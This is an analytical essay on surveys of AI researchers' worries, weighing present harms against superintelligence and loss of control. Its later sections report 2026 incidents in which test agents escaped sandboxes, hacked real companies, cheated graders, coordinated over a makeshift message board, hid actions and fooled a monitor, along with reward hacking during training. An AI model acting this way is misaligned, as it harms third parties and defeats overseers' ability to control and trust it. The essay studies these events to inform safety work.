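### Electricity

AI systems use electricity whether or not their answers are right. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% by 2030. These figures include a lot of computing unrelated to AI, and the effect on the climate depends on how the electricity is generated. Few of the UCL researchers named environmental damage as their main worry.

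### Whether AI or the economy is to blame

There is a good case that most of these harms come from the economy. A call handler who loses her job suffers mainly because she needs her wage to pay the rent, and she would suffer less where jobs are plentiful or unemployment pay is generous. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and those who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid ones. Monopolies, pollution and the careless use of personal data are older than AI, and governments already have laws against them.

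AI also creates problems that other technologies didn't. A single model can judge every applicant at ten firms, which no human recruiter could do, and a model can store a novel that nobody meant it to store. Developers also choose whether to build tools that replace workers or tools that help them, and the payroll data suggest that this choice may matter for young people. Even if the economy eventually creates new jobs, they may come too late for someone who leaves university this year.

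Developers can reduce memorisation, which is mostly a fault of the model, without any change to the economy. Job loss is mostly an economic problem, and a better model could make it worse. The ten employers could reduce their shared problem without changing the model. If each had a recruiter read a random 10% of the applications the model rejected, about 65% of the people rejected by all ten would have at least one application read by a person.

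## How worry about superintelligence compares in surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most of its respondents, surveyed in 2023, saw at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something about as bad. A year later, only 3% of the researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry. These results are compatible, because someone who thinks a disaster is possible may worry more about something else.

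### One hundred researchers and four questions

Suppose 100 researchers each give AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century and are certain that it will make fraud worse. Their answers to a survey depend on the questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What one thing worries you most? | All 100 might write "fraud" |
| How likely is extinction? | A median of 5% |
| Which of the two would be worse? | All 100 choose extinction |
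| How concerned are you about each? | Perhaps "extremely" about both |

A newspaper could accurately report either that no researcher named extinction as the main worry or that every researcher gave it a one-in-20 chance.

People seldom rank their worries by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. They also consider how soon it will come, whether they can do anything about it and how much they trust their own estimate. This can lead them to worry more about fraud than about extinction, which may seem irrational because, with 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million deaths on average, far more harm than fraud could do. A researcher who has never studied the question may write 5% because it sounds small without being zero.

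Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% may still call it their main worry, because nothing else on the list could kill everyone.

### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the 2023 survey with colleagues. They invited about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses between 5 and 24 October, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That is a response rate of about 14%. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025, but the answers predate reasoning models and useful agents.

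Grace's team asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, because a machine only slightly better than people at everything would qualify. Combining the answers gave a 50% chance that such machines would be feasible by 2047. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence, in the sense of AI vastly better than people in every profession, would follow within two years, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

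The dates depend heavily on the wording. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

The team also asked respondents how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be, and gave them one of three questions about extinction.

| What respondents judged | Respondents | Median chance | Share who gave at least 10% |
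|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

On the extinction question with 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Both figures are fair summaries, but the mean is much higher than the middle respondent's answer because a worried minority gave high estimates.

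The answers aren't fully consistent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate was higher among respondents asked about the narrower event. People often find an event more believable when told how it would happen.

The question format also affects the answers. For the first question in the table, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean for the worst was 9%. Extinction is one example of an extremely bad outcome, so it should be no more likely, but the mean on the direct question about extinction was nearly twice as high. The difference between 5% and 10% therefore means little. It is harder to dismiss the finding that 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance even with four other outcomes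 to choose from.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Researchers therefore can't be sorted into a camp that fears superintelligence and a camp that looks forward to AI.

### What other surveys found

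*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also summarises earlier surveys by other teams, which mostly produced somewhat lower numbers. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A researcher who put the chance at 1% could have agreed, because the statement was only that such a catastrophe was plausible.

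Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Superforecasters are better practised at giving small probabilities, and they have less personal reason than AI experts to think AI is important. But their record comes mostly from questions settled within a few years, and many of them know less about AI. The tournament's estimates were also for extinction alone, whereas Grace's team included permanent disempowerment, which a person might think several times more likely than extinction.

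In surveys run by different people over several years, the typical estimate among AI researchers and experts has been between 2% and 10%. Those figures are too rough to measure the danger. Grace's team makes a similar point about its own respondents, who are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. But the figures are decent evidence that concern about extreme outcomes extended well beyond a few famous researchers before 2024.

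### Misinformation ranks above runaway AI

A separate part of the AI Impacts survey is easier to compare with worries about deployed systems. In it, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table lists the five scenarios that respondents most often rated as deserving "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
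| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who chose "extreme" concern, just behind biased systems that make injustice worse. A scenario in which powerful AI systems gradually take decisions away from people ranked tenth. Even so, for each of the 11 scenarios, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved at least substantial concern.

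This is some of the best evidence that researchers worry more about familiar harms than about superintelligence, because the same people rated both on the same scale. In the UCL survey, too, more researchers named misinformation than existential risk.

A rating of concern combines how likely respondents think a harm is with how bad they think it would be. Respondents may have ranked misinformation first because they thought it nearly certain, and runaway AI lower because they thought it unlikely, even if they agreed that runaway AI would be far worse. Grace's team acknowledges that its data can't separate the two judgements.

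The respondents had mixed views on fears about advanced AI. Some of them read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of these, 54% considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. A researcher could consistently think that the problem is real but not yet urgent, and that most people who talk about it are confused.

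### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, to take its survey. According to Scientific American, he declined after reading the questions because many of them took what he called an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it.

If he is right, the survey has two problems. Someone who had never thought about extinction may assume that being asked about it means the answer should be above zero. And researchers who find the subject silly may refuse to take part, as Dietterich did, which would leave a more worried group of respondents. Grace's team checked for the second problem and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But comparing the response rates of men and women, or professors and students, can't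 show what the people who didn't answer think.

About 1,000 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if none of the roughly 17,000 people who didn't respond would have agreed, those 1,000 would still be about 5% of everyone invited. The true share is surely higher, because most people who ignore a survey do so for lack of time.

Other critics object to the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The funding is a good reason to check the wording and the sample, and it may have influenced which questions the team thought worth asking, but it doesn't show that respondents gave false answers.

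Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the result doesn't depend on one oddly worded question. The survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four wordings, and everyone who completed it answered two of them. The median was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that a single phrase didn't produce the number, but it is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because all four wordings mention extinction and everyone who saw them had agreed to take the same survey. Other teams' lower figures suggest that the framing may have raised the estimates somewhat, but they come from different years and samples, so they can't show by how much.

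### The Delphi panel and the meaning of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts about both severity and concern, so we can see where the two differ within one panel. Each expert rated the severity and likelihood of only the risks they knew well, then chose from all 24 risks the three that concerned them most for the next five years.

| Most often among the top three concerns | Share of experts |
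|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, 3 in 24 of them, or 12.5%, would have picked each risk. Even the most popular choice was picked only about twice as often, so the panel had no dominant worry.

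Overreliance came eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Competition between developers or states tied for first by severity but wasn't among the top five concerns. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. People may pick risks from outside their own field that are vivid to them, or they may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second seems likely for overreliance, because a scale built around deaths, financial losses and damaged institutions doesn't obviously cover millions of people each thinking a little less for themselves. The severity ranking is also imprecise, because the top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 and different experts rated different risks.

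The panel's probabilities sound far more alarming than those in the AI Impacts survey. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards were introduced. But an event needed to cause only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses to count as a catastrophe. At the 2025 rate, the losses Americans report from internet crime, most of it unrelated to AI, would exceed $100 billion in five years.

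Forecasting tournaments that used a higher threshold for catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for such a catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap between these estimates and the panel's presumably comes from the different definitions, though the panel's AI experts may also be more worried than the forecasters.

It would also be wrong to combine the 18 figures by treating them as separate dice. If each risk had a 10% chance and none affected the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

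1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

The experts never estimated that, and Saeri's team warns against inferring it. The risks are connected, since one cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition between states.

Superintelligence was not one of the 24 risks. The closest was probably misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards, and 9% if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Five other risks stayed above 10% even with such efforts: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The panel therefore rated misalignment as a serious risk, but lower than several that don't require an AI system to have its own goals.

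### Forecasts of harms that someone can check

Nobody can check whether an estimate such as a 5% chance of extinction is right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, avoids this problem by asking its panel about outcomes that someone will eventually measure. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be roughly 52% higher if AI capabilities advanced quickly than if they advanced slowly.

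Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the panel also saw about a 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies, which include the United States, India and Germany, would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Some experts argued that fast progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

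In these forecasts, the harm depends on how fast AI improves, and experts have tended to expect slower progress than has occurred. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public. As of December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts' date already looks too late, though this isn't quite the same test. The panel's forecasts for rapid progress therefore probably deserve more attention than those for the average case.

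Assuming that AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who expects such a system in 25 years may reasonably worry more about present-day fraud than about superintelligence. If they came to expect it in three years, they would rank superintelligence higher, even if they thought it no more dangerous than before.

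The researchers in the interview study on automated AI research were more worried. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They feared a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. The interviewers chose people with relevant knowledge and asked them about this subject, so the result doesn't show what share of all AI researchers would agree.

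Respondents to the AI Impacts survey, a less specialised sample, considered a similar argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong, so the interviewees' worry is a stronger form of a belief that many researchers already took seriously in 2023.

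### Whether researchers grew more worried in 2026

Rapid progress in AI doesn't necessarily make researchers more afraid. Between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people signed two open letters warning about AI, and the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Yet the average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 sample was smaller and came from two venues instead of six, though Grace's team found that researchers from the added venues had similar opinions.

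A newer survey suggests more caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, the AI Impacts survey asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose slower progress, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress.

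The two results don't establish that support for a slowdown rose from about a third to over half. Slowing "frontier" development affects a few companies, whereas the 2023 question covered AI progress everywhere. A researcher who wants better medical imaging as soon as possible could have chosen faster progress in 2023 and a frontier slowdown in November. The November majority also means little unless we know how the pollsters found their respondents. A sample drawn from people who work on AI safety could produce that majority even if nobody had changed their mind.

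The UCL survey shows how easily wording can create an apparent trend. In mid-2024, about 40% of its respondents rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, according to Tech Brew. In a 2023 survey, 62% preferred the current speed or a slower one, and nearly all of them would presumably have rejected that idea too. The differences are more likely to come from three teams asking different questions of different people than from support for restraint collapsing within a year and then recovering.

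AI Impacts has asked some of its questions in the same words since 2016. Asking a similar sample those questions again would be a much better test of whether opinion has changed than comparing surveys by different organisations.

### The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The clearest change in 2026 was that many people inside the leading companies voiced their worries publicly. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." The number had passed 1,200 a day after publication, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

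The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and someone who thinks a loss of control is unlikely could sign as a precaution. The signers gave varied reasons in comments beneath the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

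A petition records only the people who agree with it. The 1,171 signatories would be about 12% of the employees who could have signed if the companies had 10,000 such employees, and about 2% if they had 50,000. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement or not wanted their names on it.

The signers also had unusual incentives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, so his employees hardly risked their jobs by signing too. An employee whose managers disliked the statement might not have signed. Each company could also benefit from a rule that slowed its rivals, though it would limit the company's own products too.

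Even so, the list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, and senior safety staff at Google. These people see models before the public does, and their signatures are good evidence that the fear of losing control is common among people who build the most advanced systems. The signatures can't show whether most of the signatories' colleagues share that fear.

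### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The warnings became stronger in September, after AI systems hacked real organisations in several incidents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race towards systems that might be impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support.

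*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei published a detailed plan for slowing development and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also supported pacing it. Both men's companies agreed to give independent evaluators lasting access to their offices and systems, much like an employee's. But other technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

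Actions that involve sacrifice or risk are better evidence of worry than signatures. Coxon gave up a job, and a company that lets outsiders watch its work risks embarrassment. These actions show how strongly a few people hold their convictions, but they don't show how many researchers share them.

At the end of the month, 22 researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on AI that improves itself. They warned that losing control of such systems could, in the most extreme case, end in human extinction, according to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). They expected that within two years AI would automate most complex AI research projects of a kind that now take people months. Part of their evidence came from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI had risen from under 10% in January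 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

These warnings came partly from the same people. Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Meta's Dawn Song all signed the July statement and then helped write the September paper. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about extinction since 2023. Anyone who followed the news all year would have seen many of the same names several times, which can make a group seem larger than it is.

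Some of the statements that made headlines expressed views that were already common in the 2023 survey. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Three years earlier, between 38% and 51% of Grace's respondents, depending on the question's wording, had given a similar outcome at least a 10% chance.

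The technology has changed more clearly than the estimates of its risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points to large gains within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. A researcher whose estimate has stayed at 10% may worry more now because the danger seems closer. A survey team would see this change if it asked researchers for their main worry, but not if it asked only for a probability.

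## Whether present and long-term risks can be told apart

Many of the people who most fear superintelligence expect it soon, though it is usually called a long-term risk. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view common among people who work on AI safety: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow. Someone who believes this could call superintelligence a near-term risk and the slow loss of human skills a long-term one.

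The labels "present" and "long-term" are therefore a poor guide to what researchers disagree about. Most risks can be classified well enough by asking more precise questions, but some cases are still hard to classify, including several in 2026 in which AI agents broke into real companies' computers.

### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers used the labels and found that they mixed four questions:

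- capabilities: whether the harm comes from current systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether it affects society now or far in the future;
- certainty: whether it is well understood or speculative;
- extremity: how large it is.

Writers separated present from long-term risks using criteria such as date and how advanced the AI is. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and writers often switched between them without noticing. One guide defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

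Risks called long-term are often uncertain, severe and dependent on much more advanced AI, which is probably why the label caught on, but a risk can have some of these features without the others. In 2022, researchers at a drug company studied whether machine learning for drug discovery could also design toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites their work as evidence that such tools can make chemical weapons much easier to design. An attack is far from certain, because a terrorist would still have to make the substance and spread it, but it could kill a great many people and wouldn't require anything close to superintelligence.

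| Possible harm | System | When | Certainty | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model rejects people for their dialect | Current | Now | Well supported by tests | Serious for each person |
| Such models keep one group out of good jobs for a generation | Current | Over decades | Speculative | Large and hard to reverse |
| A terrorist uses AI to design a chemical weapon | Current | At any time | Uncertain | Possibly thousands of deaths |
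| People lose control of a superintelligence | Far more advanced | Disputed | Speculative | Possibly extinction |

Prunkl and Whittlestone worry most about the long-term harms of current AI systems, such as the possibility that today's algorithms could make inequality permanent. Researchers who study current systems may look only at immediate effects, while those who study the distant future may look only at advanced systems, so both could miss these harms.

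The labels can also hide what an argument is about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Etzioni was criticising, had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that point.

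Some disagreements are about moral priorities rather than AI. A researcher who believes society should help the worst-off first may choose to work on bias even if she is sure superintelligence is coming.

The four questions clarify these disagreements but don't settle them. Extreme harms tend to be speculative because they haven't happened yet, so a researcher with funding for one project still has to choose between working on the largest problems and working on the best understood. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge this tension.

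### The 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking a hacking test on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They found a way out, turned a shared piece of software into a message board and used it to divide up the work. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

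The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but some kept hacking because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so the extra hacking didn't raise their scores.

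Some agents read the message board and declined to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated because it had no authorisation to attack Hugging Face, then carried on when a second agent posted "GO".

Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed three similar cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later a fourth. In all four, Claude was told in its prompt it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

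Meta also disclosed an attack by one of its models, according to ABC News. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. In all these cases, testers had removed safeguards to see what the models could do.

OpenAI blamed both the way it had trained the agents and the lack of safeguards. It already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it had not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

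Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it said its cases were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as part of the simulation in its written reasoning. In September Anthropic concluded that it had trusted that reasoning too much. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence the model saw each time. Clearer signs that the targets were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

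These harms are near-term on all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions, because current systems caused them, they have already happened, nobody doubts them, and the damage was limited. Yet many researchers treat them as evidence about superintelligence, because people fear that a far more capable system would do the same things as these agents on a much larger scale.

### Security failure, unreliable product or loss of control

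In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), five University of Washington researchers said how alarming they found the hacks. Franziska Roesner, who studies computer security, was somewhat alarmed. She was worried about companies running complex, connected systems without standard safeguards and auditing, not about "runaway AI". Ryan Calo found the agents' behaviour concerning but was suspicious of the timing, and wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to look as scary as Anthropic's.

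Much of the evidence supports Roesner's reading. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if its testing partner had cut off the internet as intended.

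But poor security explains how the agents got out, not why they attacked anyone. Payroll software that a company accidentally leaves connected to the internet doesn't start hacking other companies.

The incidents also resemble the failures of an unreliable product, one that sometimes does things its users don't want. Noah Smith stressed that the risk depends on a system's access, permissions and safeguards, not just on the model. Later experiments fit this reading. One Anthropic research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but carried on in most reruns. Such inconsistency makes agents hard to trust with ordinary work. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI found that giving its agents the instructions and software of its public product could make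 them over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers.

These look like the figures for a defect that engineers are gradually fixing. The 30% is hard to interpret, though, since the newer models did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation, and they were right. A large reduction may also be too small when agents work in groups. Suppose a fix cuts the chance that an agent attacks from 10% to 0.1%. Among 700 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still

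1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ = 50%.

One may be enough if it can share its discoveries with the rest.

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control. Chirag Shah, also at the University of Washington, thought such hacks could be more devastating than AI's other harms and that people might not have time to react. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Perhaps the most worrying evidence is that, in Anthropic's tests of its new monitors, one type would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

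OpenAI lost sight of its agents for days but stopped them once it noticed them, so this was a lesser failure than a full loss of control. Anthropic found that its models never pursued goals beyond the exercise, never worked with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done, and concluded that their behavior was not a new kind of misalignment. The OpenAI case is less reassuring, since hundreds of agents cooperated and, according to ABC News, tried to hide what they had done.

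These readings are compatible as accounts of what happened, but they differ mainly on what to fix and how long the fix will last. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with security experts that the Hugging Face attack was mainly a security problem, and say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. They think those methods will need much more investment to be enough for more capable agents. They would put additional money into control before alignment, which means training agents to have the right aims. Anthropic regards secure computers as only one of several necessary defences and wants a model to behave well when the other defences fail.

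Better security would probably have prevented the damage in 2026. Whether it can prevent such damage in the future depends on how quickly agents get better at escaping, so the fear of losing control is based more on a forecast than on anything that happened in July.

### Whether both kinds of risk have the same cause

A bias in a hospital's software and an agent that hacks a company arguably come from the same weakness in how developers train models, though they seem to have little in common. A developer can't train a model directly on what people want, so it chooses something measurable as a stand-in. The model then learns to do well on the stand-in, even where that differs from what people wanted.

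The algorithm that judged how ill patients were by the cost of their care is a clear example. It ranked Black patients too low because the health system had spent less on them, yet it was predicting costs, as its developers had trained it to do.

OpenAI found an agent doing something similar during training. The agent was rewarded if its recreation of a piece of software passed a test. It found a flaw in the testing system, used it to copy the original software, and earned a high reward. If honest attempts succeed 10% of the time and copying succeeds 60% of the time, reinforcement learning will favour copying. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that model then went far beyond what the researchers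 had intended in pursuing a test score.

Developers could remove much of the bias in the hospital's algorithm by replacing cost with a better measure of illness. But improving the test may not stop an agent from cheating, because an agent, unlike the hospital's algorithm, can search for loopholes, and a more capable agent will find ones that a weaker agent would miss. This is why some researchers expect the problem to grow as AI improves, even though they think the basic fault is an old one.

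The stand-in also doesn't explain everything. A fraudster who asks a model for a convincing email gets what he wanted, and a model with little knowledge of a dialect may have been trained on too few examples of it. Even for agents, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. The behaviour didn't become more common during the reinforcement learning runs it checked, which suggests that the rewards had not directly produced it.

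Better ways to measure what people want would help with some present harms and some that researchers fear in the long term. But a company that fixes the bias in its hiring model learns very little about whether its AI agents will stay within their permissions.

### Existential risk by accumulation

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this division is too sharp, because many smaller harms could together lead to a catastrophe.

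She contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, it happens through one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal and takes over. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord rules out the second kind by definition, since he uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. But extinction is just as bad when it comes slowly, so his definition doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

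Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined 2040 in which fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, citizens resist surveillance, so governments increase it, which weakens democracy further. A shock that a healthy society would have survived could then make the system collapse.

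The argument depends on whether damage outpaces repair. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, AI removes 5 units a year, and courts, voters and engineers restore 3. After 25 years it has 50 units left, and a shock of 60 units, which it could have survived at the start, destroys it. If they restore 5 units a year instead, its resilience stays at 100.

That is also where the hypothesis is most open to objection. Societies respond to harm, as the EU did when it banned "nudification" tools, and they have recovered from world wars, plagues and depressions. An existential catastrophe requires a permanent collapse, and Kasirzadeh doesn't make clear why the unemployment, surveillance and fake videos in the scenario would prevent people from ever rebuilding. The scenario also includes engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, but these could be catastrophic even in a healthy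 society, so they may account for most of the scenario's risk.

Kasirzadeh can reply that her model allows for partial recoveries, and that recovery is harder when people no longer agree on basic facts and the same AI systems run services from banking to electricity. This is plausible, but she doesn't estimate how likely damage is to outpace recovery. Her argument shows that a present harm can contribute to an existential risk, but not that most do, and she says that not all of them have existential implications.

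### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject a sharp break between present and future AI, but they are much less worried about a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They object to treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

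If they are right, AI's large effects will arrive gradually as people and organisations adapt to it, and governments should prepare for specific dangers and make society more resilient. Drastic measures to stop a superintelligence could make things worse.

Critics reply that a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike any other. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it isn't clear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too.

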